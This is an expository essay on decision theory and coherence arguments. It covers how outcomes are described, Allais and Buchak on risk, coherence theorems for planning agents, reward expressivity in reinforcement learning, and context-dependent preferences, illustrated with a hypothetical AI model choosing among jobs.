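Mamou accepts that decision theory can't be used to choose between descriptions, and argues that it was never meant for that. In a textbook problem about bets on the color of a ball, the outcomes are sums of money. This assumes that the bettor doesn't also enjoy looking at red balls. If she did, the outcomes should have included the ball's color. Mamou's "relevance claim" is that whoever states a decision problem assumes its description contains everything the agent cares about. Maurice may say that three outcomes capture all that matters to him, or that four do, but he can't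 say both. His preferences form a cycle if there are three outcomes, but not if there are four. Determining which description is right would require a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out.

Mamou keeps the two theories apart because we couldn't otherwise tell where a mistake is. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, subjects are told that a disease threatens 600 people. Most prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options are described by the number of deaths, most prefer the gamble to letting 400 die for certain. These preferences are inconsistent if the subjects care only about how many people live. But if "saved" and "not dead" mean different things to them, the mistake may be in our description rather than in their reasoning.

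The relevance claim stops people from changing the description after the fact to excuse a bad choice. But it doesn't settle the case of Herb, who can say from the start that the pairing of shares matters to him. Filipović argues that if the missing theory always follows the agent's interests, it will rule out almost nothing, and that if it overrides them, it needs a standard such as Broome's and the relevance claim becomes redundant.

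One might hope to avoid the choice of description by using the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, which gives the same advice however finely one divides the outcomes. In that theory the desirability of a coarse outcome is an average of the desirabilities of its finer versions, weighted by their probabilities:

Des(home) = Des(home, cowardly) × P(cowardly | home) + Des(home, not cowardly) × P(not cowardly | home).

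If staying home is worth 10 to Maurice without cowardice and 0 with it, and each is equally likely, home is worth 5. With Rome at 6 and mountaineering at 4, home ranks between them and there is no cycle. But whenever Maurice chooses, he knows which alternative he is turning down, so the probability of cowardice is 0 or 1. Home is then worth 10 when the alternative is Rome and 0 when it is mountaineering, and his choices form the same cycle as before. Mamou concludes that Jeffrey's theory does not solve the problem.

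### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović proposes that we stop splitting outcomes and treat an outcome as something that an agent can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. Staying home is then one outcome, whatever Maurice turned down. History can still make two outcomes different. A stolen $100 differs from a $100 gift, for instance, because that difference doesn't depend on the alternatives.

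This makes both Maurice's and Herb's preferences intransitive. Filipović accepts that and gives up the claim that rationality always requires transitivity. He thinks it does only in some domains, and that someone like Maurice, who compares options by several characteristics that matter only in certain pairings, can rationally have cyclic preferences. If Maurice finds all three options acceptable, he can take the first one that comes along, and the cycle won't affect him.

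One argument for coarse outcomes is that money pumps depend on them. Suppose Maurice treats staying home as two different outcomes, one cowardly and one not, and is about to go mountaineering. A travel agent offers him Rome instead for a small fee, and he accepts. He then pays another fee to stay home. When the agent offers him the mountains again, staying home would be cowardly, so he pays a third time to go. He is going mountaineering, as he was at the start, but has less money, even though his ranking of the fine-grained outcomes is transitive.

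Broome replies that this is unfair to Maurice. The last offer turns home without cowardice into home with cowardice, as if someone had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the travel agent uses no trick or secret information, and that in a money-pump argument, transitive preferences are supposed to protect an agent from exactly such trades. Both points seem right. The offer does leave Maurice worse off by his own standards, so his payments needn't be evidence of a fault in his preferences. But then the money pump can't be used to argue for transitivity among finely split outcomes, since an agent can satisfy transitivity there and still pay three times.

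Filipović also cites a review by the psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig (2016), which covered more than 100 studies of people who violated axioms of rationality and found no evidence that anyone had money-pumped them. The main drawback of his proposal is that someone has to specify where transitivity applies, and he admits that this work is far from complete. The proposal also brings back a version of Broome's problem, because to excuse Maurice and still criticize Herb, we have to explain why transitivity applies to choosing shares but not to choosing a holiday.

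### Splitting the outcomes of lotteries

Independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries, has the same problem. The French economist Maurice Allais designed its most famous counterexample. In the first of two choices, p₁ pays 100 million francs for certain, while q₁ pays 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second choice, p₂ pays 100 million with probability 0.11, and q₂ pays 500 million with probability 0.10. Allais thought it reasonable to choose p₁ and q₂. The prizes can be assigned to a hundred numbered balls in an urn:

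| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The two choices differ only in what balls 12–100 pay, and within each choice p and q pay the same on those balls. If u(0) = 0, choosing p₁ over q₁ requires 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500), and choosing q₂ over p₂ requires the opposite inequality, so no utility function of money fits both.

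The usual redescription treats the zero on ball 11 as two different outcomes. Someone who chose q₁ and draws that ball regrets giving up a certain fortune, while someone who chose q₂ feels little regret because they would probably have won nothing anyway. Suppose u(100) = 1, u(500) = 1.2, the regretful zero is worth −2, and any other zero is worth 0. The expected utility of q₁ is then 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, less than the 1 for p₁, while q₂ gets 0.12 against 0.11 for p₂. Allais's choices of p₁ and q₂ therefore maximize expected utility.

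The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that with such flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero". Baccelli and Mongin add that the redescription is incomplete. A person prone to regret should also feel some after choosing p₁ and drawing one of balls 1–10, which would have paid 500 million under q₁. If that regret lowers the utility of those draws by just 0.2, the expected utility of p₁ falls to 0.98 and q₁ becomes the better choice. So the result depends on how much regret we assign to each outcome. They also object that the redescription makes the axiom hold only because it no longer applies, and that it permits Allais's choices without explaining them. They found that a worked-out theory of regret or disappointment can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

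*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) applies the same idea more generally by letting utility depend on both what happens and what would have happened under the other available decisions. Critics had argued that such preferences can be intransitive or open to money pumps. The paper proves that they satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms once each outcome includes the counterfactual results. The criticism can still hold if outcomes include only what actually happens.

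The philosopher Lara Buchak instead defends Allais's choices without splitting any outcomes. In her theory, people have an attitude to risk in addition to utilities and probabilities. An agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². Thoma and Weisberg discuss a dollar version of the problem in which Buchak gives $0 a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. With r(p) = p², the gamble that corresponds to q₁ is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 ≈ 0.990, less than the certain million. In the second choice, the gamble on $5 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and the one on $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 ≈ 0.012, so Allais's preferred option has the higher value in both choices.

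Buchak argues that ordinary expected utility theory can't represent such an agent even with finer outcomes. If we split outcomes without limit, we can attribute almost any utilities and probabilities to the agent, but if we limit the splitting, she argues, we can't assign utilities consistently. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2020), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. He avoids both problems by making each outcome a pair, the result and the act that led to it, and building the agent's attitude to risk into the utility of the pair.

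Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* with an example. An act has three possible results with utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With r(p) = p², the act's value under her theory is 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14. The redescription assigns the three pairs new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, whose ordinary expected value is also 4.14. She had earlier rejected a similar scheme because its numbers depended on the order in which equally good results were listed. Buchak concedes that Pettigrew's version solves this problem by treating equally good results together.

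However, the best result now has the lowest utility, although the agent would rather have it for certain than either of the others. The zero point of a utility scale is also arbitrary, so we may subtract 3 from each original utility, leaving 0, 2 and 3. The redescribed utilities then become 0, 2.2 and 1.2. The pair with the worst result had a higher utility than the pair with the best on the original scale, but now has a lower one, even though both scales represent the same preferences among acts. So although the redescription fits the agent's choices, we can't use Pettigrew's function to find out how the agent ranks these fine-grained outcomes, if it ranks them at all.

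Buchak's theory also needs a rule for when two outcomes count as the same. Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue in *No escape from Allais* that the theory applies only when outcomes include everything that matters to the agent, and that the usual Allais choices are then hard to recover from it.

### Back to the three jobs

If we split debugging by the job that the assistant turned down for it, the assistant's cycle becomes the ranking

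debugging(translating) ≻ translating ≻ archive ≻ debugging(archive).

The assistant could have a reason for this, as Maurice does. Perhaps the program and the archive belong to the same client, who would be hurt if the assistant chose a routine bug over the family letters. Or the assistant could be like Herb and simply like debugging less whenever the archive is the alternative.

To use Broome's rule, a tester has to find out whether the client would be hurt and decide whether an assistant can reasonably care about that. If the answer to both is yes, the assistant passes. But it would also pass if it knew nothing about the client, because the rule depends on whether a good reason exists, not on the assistant's own reason.

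A tester who follows Dreier can ask the assistant whether it would prefer debugging, with only the translation turned down, to sorting the archive. Two more questions ask it to compare translating with debugging(archive), and the two kinds of debugging with each other. An answer that contradicts the ranking reveals a real cycle. But the tester needs to know that the assistant's answers about impossible choices are related to how it makes possible ones, and even then an assistant like Herb can answer all three questions without contradicting the ranking.

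Pettit's rule requires a list of the properties that the assistant cares about, which the tester can check by experiment. If the client's feelings explain the cycle, the cycle should disappear when the archive belongs to someone else. If the assistant still chooses the archive over debugging, the tester has identified the wrong property. The list must exclude "being the alternative to the archive", or no result could count against the assistant.

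On Mamou's view, the tester must choose a description of the outcomes that includes everything relevant to the assistant. The assistant fails the test if the description has three outcomes but passes if it has four, and the tester can't tell from the recorded choices which description is correct. *Objects of revealed preference* similarly argues that when someone picks an apple over a banana, we can't tell from the choice alone how to represent the option, because the apple might be made of wax.

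Filipović's rule is the easiest to apply, because it counts debugging as the same job whatever the assistant turned down. The assistant's preferences form a cycle under either explanation, so the tester needn't know its motives. The tester does need to know whether it is reasonable to require transitivity in this setting. If the assistant can keep paying a cent to swap one job for another, its cycle can cost the company money. If it gets each day's offers one at a time and takes the first acceptable job, the cycle may never make any difference.

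## When must the outcomes an agent values occur?

We can count debugging as the same job no matter what the assistant turned down to do it, but that doesn't specify when the debugging has to happen. The assistant might care about which job it is doing at each moment, which job it has when the day ends, or the full order in which it does its jobs.

### States or histories

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compares the first and last of these possibilities in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. If outcomes are momentary states, a coherent agent acts as if every state s had a fixed value R(s), and as if the total worth of being in s were

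U(s) = R(s) + the highest expected U of the next state that any available action offers.

If outcomes are whole histories, a coherent agent's choices may depend on the past in any way at all.

Ngo illustrates the difference with a traveler who makes a round trip from San Francisco through San Jose and Berkeley and, like Yudkowsky's taxi passenger, pays $50 for each leg. If outcomes are histories, the traveler may like going in a circle. The trip is incoherent if outcomes are the three cities and the traveler could have stayed in any of them. One of the cities is at least as good as the other two, so a traveler who gets there should stay and save the fare.

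That verdict also depends on assuming that the traveler would rather keep the money. If a state includes how much money the traveler has, San Francisco with $1,000 and San Francisco with $850 are different states, and a utility function that assigns higher utility to having less money fits the whole trip.

Since Yudkowsky treats such a trip as incoherent, Ngo infers that he can't have histories in mind. But no coherence theorem requires utilities to attach to states, so anyone who expects advanced AI to be coherent in this sense needs a further argument.

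### Goals that extend over time

Ngo objects that valuing only states rules out some reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book so good that at least one person reads it every year for the next thousand years. No single state shows whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a great song in full. She wouldn't be satisfied if she played only the last note and falsely believed she had played the rest.

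Adding up the values of successive states doesn't help. Suppose the author cares about only two years, and the book has value to her only if someone reads it in both. A reader in the first year alone is worth 0, so the state in which someone reads the book that year adds 0 to the sum. The same is true of the second year. Having readers in both years is then worth 0 + 0 = 0, even though that is what she wants.

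Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules or try to be virtuous also care about histories, and that almost everyone does this some of the time. His example from AI is Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limit on the time and resources it uses. Such a limit applies to a whole run of the service. A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an essay that defends coherence tests, gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honor and integrity along the way. Bob is planning for the distant future, but he cares about more than the state of his bank account in ten years.

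One could reply that the laws of physics seem to be reversible, so the exact present state of the universe determines whether someone read the book in any past year. Ngo answers that expectations about AI shouldn't depend on such microscopic detail. If the reply worked, utilities over states would also be as permissive as utilities over histories.

### No state occurs twice

The traveler who returns to San Francisco is a few hours older and remembers the trip. Ngo argues that this is, strictly speaking, a new state, so even an agent that values only states never faces the same choice twice. Davidson and colleagues had earlier made the same point about alternatives at different times.

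People usually ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think they have been inconsistent, although only the second ice cream comes with a memory of refusing the first. But a tester can't ignore memories altogether. An agent may go from a good place to a bad one and back to learn something, which looks like a pointless loop unless its state includes what it learned.

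Ngo concludes that behavior can be incoherent only relative to the features of the world that people consider important, excluding features that extend over time. The theorems don't mention what people consider important. He therefore proposes talking about goal-directedness, as Shah does, instead of using formal coherence to predict behavior, though he admits that this is partly subjective. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, but that he stood by the essay's overall argument.

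### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, show that restricting when valued outcomes can occur can give a coherence test some content. In their setup, the agent values only the state at some final time T, and everything before T matters only as a way of reaching that state.

In the theorem's setting, the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the two together determine the next state. The policy may depend on the time as well as the state. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only under the trivial assignment of values, which gives every final state the same value.

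The proof works backward from the end. Let u(s) be the value of ending in state s, and let V(s, t) be the best final value that the agent can still get from state s at time t. Then

V(s, T) = u(s), and

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach next.

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a next state with the highest V.

Suppose the assistant can switch to any of its three jobs every hour, but only the job it has at five o'clock counts, and its policy is never to switch. If it is doing A at four o'clock, it stays in A although it could switch to B, so the policy can be optimal only if u(A) ≥ u(B). The same reasoning starting from B gives u(B) ≥ u(A), and repeating it with C shows that all three jobs must have equal value for the policy to be optimal. An assistant that cared which job it had at five o'clock would switch out of at least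 one of them.

In this example, only the last move can be a mistake. If u(A) = 3, u(B) = 2 and u(C) = 1, then every job has a value of 3 at any earlier hour, because the assistant can still switch to A. It can switch between jobs all day and still act optimally, as long as it moves to A at four. Earlier moves matter only when they remove options. For example, if the assistant can't leave the archive once it starts there, entering it at ten in the morning lowers the highest final value it can reach by 2.

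For the general case, Wentworth and Lorell consider two states that occur at the same time, where the agent can move from either one to X or Y. If the policy picks X from one and Y from the other, then X and Y must have the same V. The V of each is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from it, so those two final states must have equal values. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, only uniform values fit the policy.

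Wentworth and Lorell add that these are the only policies the test excludes. That is true only if longer cycles also count as inconsistent choices. For example, the assistant might have three starting points that each offer only two jobs, and pick A over B from the first, B over C from the second, and C over A from the third. It never reverses a choice between the same two jobs, yet u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(A), so all three values must be equal. The last step of their proof does treat cycles as inconsistencies. More exactly, each choice implies an inequality between two final states, and a policy fails if the inequalities lead from every final state to every other.

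An agent can fairly easily avoid failing in this strict sense. Suppose we add a fourth job, D, which the assistant always leaves at the first chance, while it still stays in A, B and C. Its policy is now optimal if A, B and C each have a value of 1 and D has a value of 0. The test still shows that the assistant can't have a strict preference among A, B and C.

### The cookie, the carrot and the pizza

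*Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives a smaller case with a single step. A system that has a cookie at time 1 chooses to have a carrot at time 2, although it could keep the cookie. If it starts with a carrot, it chooses a pizza, and if it starts with a pizza, it chooses a cookie. If the choices are optimal, then at time 2

V(carrot) ≥ V(cookie), V(pizza) ≥ V(carrot) and V(cookie) ≥ V(pizza),

so all three have the same value. If we also require the system to randomize between equally good options, there is no solution at all, because the system doesn't randomize.

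The traveler makes three choices one after another, so San Francisco has changed slightly by the end. Here the system makes each choice at time 1 and gets the result at time 2, in three separate runs. The cookie it gives up in one run and the cookie it gets in another are both outcomes at time 2, so no state has to recur. But the tester has to know what the system would do from all three starting points, and count a cookie as the same outcome whether the system kept it or got it by trading a pizza.

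The essay leads up to this example by discussing computer programs that store intermediate results. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. If a program has stored 3, 5 and 11 as consecutive entries, we can tell that something went wrong without looking at any other entry, because 3 + 5 is not 11.

A planner's stored values obey a similar rule. In the essay's example, a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, and only the final number earns points. From 23, the four permitted operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. So the value of having 23 after five turns must equal the value of having the best of those four numbers after six. This holds however many points each final number earns.

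So if a system chooses its actions by consulting stored or learned values, a tester can check those values against each other without knowing what the system ultimately wants. If the values violate the rule, acting on them doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. The essay suggests that people's values often break the rule. For example, someone may learn from a slogan that spreading it is very important, even if doing so serves nothing they ultimately care about.

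### Rewards along the way

The result depends on the agent getting no rewards before the final time. Suppose again that u(A) = 3, u(B) = 2 and u(C) = 1, but that the assistant also gets a reward of 5 for each hour in which it doesn't switch jobs. If it is doing C at four o'clock, staying is worth 5 + 1 = 6 and switching to A is worth only 3. Never switching is now optimal, even though the final jobs have different values. Wentworth and Lorell note that, as in Shah's construction, large enough rewards for following any policy will make it optimal.

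The check on stored values fails in a similar way. A reply under *Coherence of Caches and Agents* shows how to find short-term rewards that justify any table of values whatever. With the sign corrected, the reward for being in state s at time t is

r(s, t) = V(s, t) − the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states that the agent can reach next.

If the player's table gives 23 a value of 50 after five turns, but the best number within reach has a value of only 40 after six, then a reward of 10 for having 23 after five turns makes up the difference. Rewards like this, which depend on the state and the time but not on the action, can make any table of values consistent, but not every policy. The assistant that always stays put would still be consistent only if all three jobs had the same value at every later hour, since it can always reach the other two.

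Wentworth and Lorell don't need to ban intermediate rewards completely. In the discussion under their theorem, a reader asks about an agent that cares about the state at one intermediate time as well as the final state. The reply is that the theorem can be extended to occasional rewards, but applies only to the stretches of "empty space" between them. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Any field can be produced if charges can be placed anywhere, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges.

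On this view, coherence constrains agents that make long-term plans. If an agent's choices are incoherent with respect to distant outcomes, any utility function that fits them must be mostly about things that happen sooner. This answers Shah's example of a robot whose utility function is about its own twitches, but not Ngo's example of a musician who cares about every note and leaves hardly any empty space.

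### Paths that never meet

The theorem also requires different paths to lead to the same state. One commenter imagines a building with a front door, a side door and two prize rooms. An agent that goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door can't strictly prefer either room. But if the agent gets 3 points for walking straight ahead, and the final state includes how it got there, then "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states, and its choices are optimal.

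Another commenter describes the extreme case, in which the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths ever meet. Each path then has its own final state, so whatever the agent does, we can give a value of 1 to the state where it ends up and 0 to all others. Someone concedes this in a reply, but stresses that the theorem assumes an agent that can observe the whole state at every step, but no real agent can observe every particle.

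If physics is reversible, perhaps two different histories never lead to exactly the same state. The commenter notes that a wish never to use one's little finger could then, in principle, be restated as a wish about the exact speeds of air molecules on January 1, 2050. But many histories lead to states that nobody could tell apart by measurement. Someone who cares only about what a ledger contains in 2050 can do as they like for 25 years and then alter the entries. If nobody can alter the ledger, caring about its contents amounts to caring about what happened before 2050.

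Limiting what the assistant values to the final state makes a coherence test meaningful only if the description of that state leaves out most of the past, including any complete log of the assistant's actions.

### Five outcome spaces

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied the same restrictions from the perspective of a designer, who wants rewards that can express as many goals as possible. A tester, by contrast, wants an outcome space that some behavior fails to fit. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective. They call one way at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

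Assigning a number to each whole history is one of the more expressive ways to specify an agent's goals, though the result is usually too complex to optimize in practice. It still can't make randomizing strictly better than every alternative, as in the example of the coin-tossing robot. Some methods in the comparison can do this because they also reward or penalize the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

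Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that such rewards can't express some tasks. One is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down. If all four are optimal, so is a policy that goes left in some squares and up in others, which the task forbids.

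Two states are enough to show why. Suppose the assistant visits desk X and then desk Y, and at each desk it can press left or right. We want it to press left at exactly one of the desks. Write x(L) for the reward for pressing left at desk X, and so on. If both acceptable policies are best, then

x(L) + y(R) ≥ x(L) + y(L), so y(R) ≥ y(L), and

x(R) + y(L) ≥ x(R) + y(R), so y(L) ≥ y(R).

The two rewards at desk Y are therefore equal. The two at desk X are equal by the same argument, so pressing left at both desks is just as good. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were impossible to express.

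These results are about sets of policies. Rewards on states and actions can still make any single deterministic policy optimal if it depends only on the current state, as the earlier constructions showed. But if an agent acts differently in the same state because of something the state doesn't record, such rewards can explain its behavior only as indifference between those actions.

Removing actions from the reward excludes more. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the derivation from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of taking action a in state s is

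Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, V(s′) is the value of being there, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The sum runs over all possible next states. R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out when we compare them. The policy is optimal if and only if it always picks an action with the highest expected V of the next state. Actions matter only for where they lead, so if both buttons give the assistant job A and have no other effect, it can't strictly prefer the left one.

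Rewards on states can still depend on time. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines state-only rewards as those that are equal for all actions at a given state and step, so they can change from one step to the next. With such rewards, the assistant may like debugging in the morning and sorting letters in the afternoon. If only the final state has value, it can't value what it does in the morning for its own sake.

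In the table, each outcome space excludes everything that the ones above it exclude. The last column uses the earlier example of the assistant that can switch to any job every hour but never switches.

| What utility may depend on | Strict preferences it excludes | An excluded goal | When staying put is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history, including actions | None between two histories | Tossing a fair coin for its own sake | For some utility function, whatever the jobs are worth |
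| A sum of rewards for states and actions | Those that depend on events the state doesn't record | Playing a song in full, if nothing records the earlier notes | For some rewards, whatever the final jobs are worth |
| A sum of rewards for states | Those between actions with the same effects on the state | Pressing the left button for its own sake | Only if all jobs are equally good |
| The final state | Those between routes to the same final state | Taking the scenic route | Only if all jobs are equally good at the end |
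| The final amount of one quantity, such as money, with more being better | Those between final states with the same amount, and those for a smaller amount | Spending money on a holiday | Only if all jobs leave the assistant with the same amount |

When outcomes are measured by a single quantity and there is no risk, the tester doesn't have to search for a utility function, because the agent fails if it chooses a smaller amount even once. When there is risk, the agent may still be cautious or bold. In the discussion under the theorem, a coauthor says that he used to defend coherence arguments by pointing to measurable resources that people care about, but now prefers to talk about distant outcomes. He was answering a reader who objected that an AI could have preferences about a resource without trying to get as much of it as possible.

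### What the tester has to know

The theorem uses the agent's whole policy. A single run can't show an inconsistency, because the state where it ends may be the most valuable one. To find out whether the assistant always stays put, the tester has to start it in each job and watch the last move. Abel and colleagues give an example of a difference that remains hidden, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent can't reach from its starting point. Both policies have the same value at that starting point, so no reward can make one better than the other.

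Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. They think it would be easy to add randomness to the effects of actions, but uncertainty about the current state breaks the proof. V(s, t) assumes the agent can choose the best action for its current state, which it can't do without knowing that state. The assistant might stay in C because it doesn't know it is doing C, or because it believes the other buttons are broken. If a tester may attribute any beliefs to it, staying put no longer shows that it is indifferent among the jobs. An agent that is uncertain about the state may also change it just to leave itself a note, which looks pointless to an observer who ignores the note.

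The tester also has to describe states in the way that matters to the agent. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) point out in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning construct their own states, which may never contain everything relevant to what happens next. The agent may therefore distinguish situations that the tester counts as one state, or treat situations that the tester distinguishes as the same.

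Perfect optimality, by contrast, isn't essential. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best possible result by a small amount ε, staying put implies that the values of the final jobs differ by at most ε.

The theorem also doesn't involve any trades, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would try to run a money pump. A commenter replies that it avoids money pumps only by assuming that the agent has utilities for outcomes, which coherence theorems usually try to derive from preferences. The theorem does make that assumption. It shows which policies can't be the pursuit of a final state, but it doesn't give an agent with such a policy any reason to change it.

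### Policies that ignore their own later choices

If the goal is known, one can instead measure how well an agent's present choices fit its future ones. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) studies models that learn to predict actions and then choose by estimating which actions usually come before success. Such a model makes a new estimate before each action.

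Their example is a race in the mountains. A runner can take a fast trail over a ridge or a slow one through a forest. The ridge trail forks, and one branch leads to the finish while the other ends in a chasm. Both branches of the forest trail lead to the finish, but so slowly that the runner succeeds with probability 3/4. Suppose the model has learned from runners who choose at random at every fork. Half of those who took the ridge succeeded, as did three quarters of those who took the forest, so the model chooses the ridge with probability

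(1/2) / (1/2 + 3/4) = 0.4.

But if the model reaches the fork on the ridge, it chooses the same way again and always avoids the chasm, so the ridge would lead it to success every time. Its first choice relies on the record of careless runners and doesn't account for what the model itself would do later. In terms of stored values, it has assigned the ridge 1/2 when the correct value is 1.

Karwowski and Douglas define incoherence as the gap between a policy and a second policy calculated from the first one's future success. In one version, the second policy picks each action with a probability proportional to the chance of success if the original policy makes all later choices. For the runner, the second policy takes the ridge with probability 1 / (1 + 3/4) ≈ 0.57 instead of 0.4. They measure the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the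 same and grows as they differ more. Here it is about 0.06. A runner who took the ridge 57 percent of the time would be coherent by this measure but not optimal, because always taking the ridge would succeed more often.

This kind of incoherence is meaningful because the analyst fixes the goal in advance. If the runner could also value a walk in the forest for its own sake, choosing the forest 60 percent of the time needn't be a mistake. We can therefore use the measure to check whether an agent takes its own later behavior into account when pursuing a given goal, but not to find out what the agent wants.

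Retraining the model on its own actions reduces its incoherence. One round of retraining, on data that includes the model's success on the ridge, raises its probability of choosing the ridge from 0.4 to about 0.47. Each further round multiplies the odds of choosing the ridge by 4/3. Karwowski and Douglas prove that such retraining never lowers the average reward. They also prove that if the original model gives every action some chance, the policy approaches an optimal one, so the incoherence disappears in the limit.

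Karwowski and Douglas also tested the measure on 140 small random environments with between 4 and 122 states. Over four rounds of retraining, rewards rose as incoherence fell, and the correlation between reward and coherence within each environment averaged 0.98. Incoherence also tended to be higher where the action that would be best if later choices were random differs from the one that is actually best, with a correlation of about 0.4. All these environments were small enough to calculate every value exactly. To find out how incoherent larger systems are, they suggest training sequence models on games such as chess.

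## May an agent's preferences differ from one context to another?

Suppose the company now tells its assistant at the start of each conversation whether it is a tutor or a coder. The assistant picks translating over debugging when it is a tutor, but does the reverse when it is a coder. If outcomes are just jobs, no utility function fits both choices unless it assigns the two jobs equal utility. If outcomes also include the role, translating as a tutor and translating as a coder are different outcomes, so the choices no longer conflict.

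The context of a choice is everything about the situation other than the options themselves, including the agent's role, the wording of the question and the preceding conversation. A tester who pools choices from several contexts assumes that these features don't affect what the agent values. But if every feature is allowed to affect it, no two choices ever have to agree, because no two conversations are exactly alike.

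### Three explanations of a reversal

The role may change what the jobs lead to. If an assistant can't run programs when it works as a tutor, debugging in that role means guessing at errors, and the assistant has a good reason to avoid it even if its values stay constant. In *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) give the example of a matchmaker choosing a man for a particular woman. The best choice depends on the woman, but a rational matchmaker regards matching the same man with two different women as two different outcomes. Salant and Rubinstein therefore don't count the woman as a "frame", their term for information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The order of names on a ballot is a frame, and so is an online shop's choice of default product.

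The assistant may instead care about the role itself, perhaps because it thinks a tutor ought to do language work whatever the results. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, and against it if they haven't. The reform and its consequences are the same in both cases, and so are the professor's values, which include a concern for how the vote came about.

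Or the assistant may have separate values that different roles activate. Dietrich and List's character Chocoholic Coco doesn't care which fruit he takes from a basket unless one is covered in chocolate. The smell then makes him hungry, and he takes the largest fruit. Coco has no opinion about the smell itself, but it changes which properties of the fruit matter to him. Shard theory describes human values in a similar way.

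The assistant's two choices fit all three explanations. A tester can give the tutor the coder's tools to check whether the jobs lead to different results. It is harder to tell whether the assistant cares about its role or has separate values for each role. In Dietrich and List's model, the same choices can come from constant preferences over options that the agent perceives differently in each context, or from changing preferences over the same options.

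To keep this model from fitting everything, the analyst has to list the properties of options and contexts that might matter. If two contexts have the same listed properties, the agent must care about the same things in both. Suppose the assistant works as a tutor on both Monday and Tuesday, but prefers translating on Monday and debugging on Tuesday. The model can't explain the change unless the list includes the day of the week. Dietrich and List advise against listing every logically possible property, because the model could then explain almost any choices.

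### Choice with frames

Salant and Rubinstein describe a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of available options and f is the frame. The agent's choice is written c(A, f). In the case closest to the assistant's, each frame has its own ordering of the options, and the agent always chooses the option in A that ranks highest in that ordering. The tutor and the coder must then each be consistent, but they may disagree with each other about every job.

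An agent can still fail this requirement within a single frame. Suppose someone likes z best, then y, then x, but has time to consider only the first two available options on a list that runs x, y, z. Offered all three, they choose y because they never get to z. Offered only y and z, they choose z. No single preference ordering produces both choices. A tester who offered only pairs would miss this failure, since the person considers both options in every pair and always picks the one they like better.

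The tester also has to record the frame. In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person ranks x above y and y above z, but takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. The choices are consistent within each mood. An observer who doesn't know about the moods sees the person take x or z from all three, but never y. A preference that explains this must rank x or z strictly above y. No preference can do so and also fit the person's choices from pairs, because the person sometimes chooses y over x and sometimes chooses y over z.

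Even without a common ordering, some comparisons may hold in every frame. If both the tutor and the coder pick debugging over the archive, we can say that the assistant prefers debugging to the archive in either role, though we can't say this about debugging and translating. If each role has an ordering, their shared preferences never form a cycle, but they may leave many pairs of jobs unranked.

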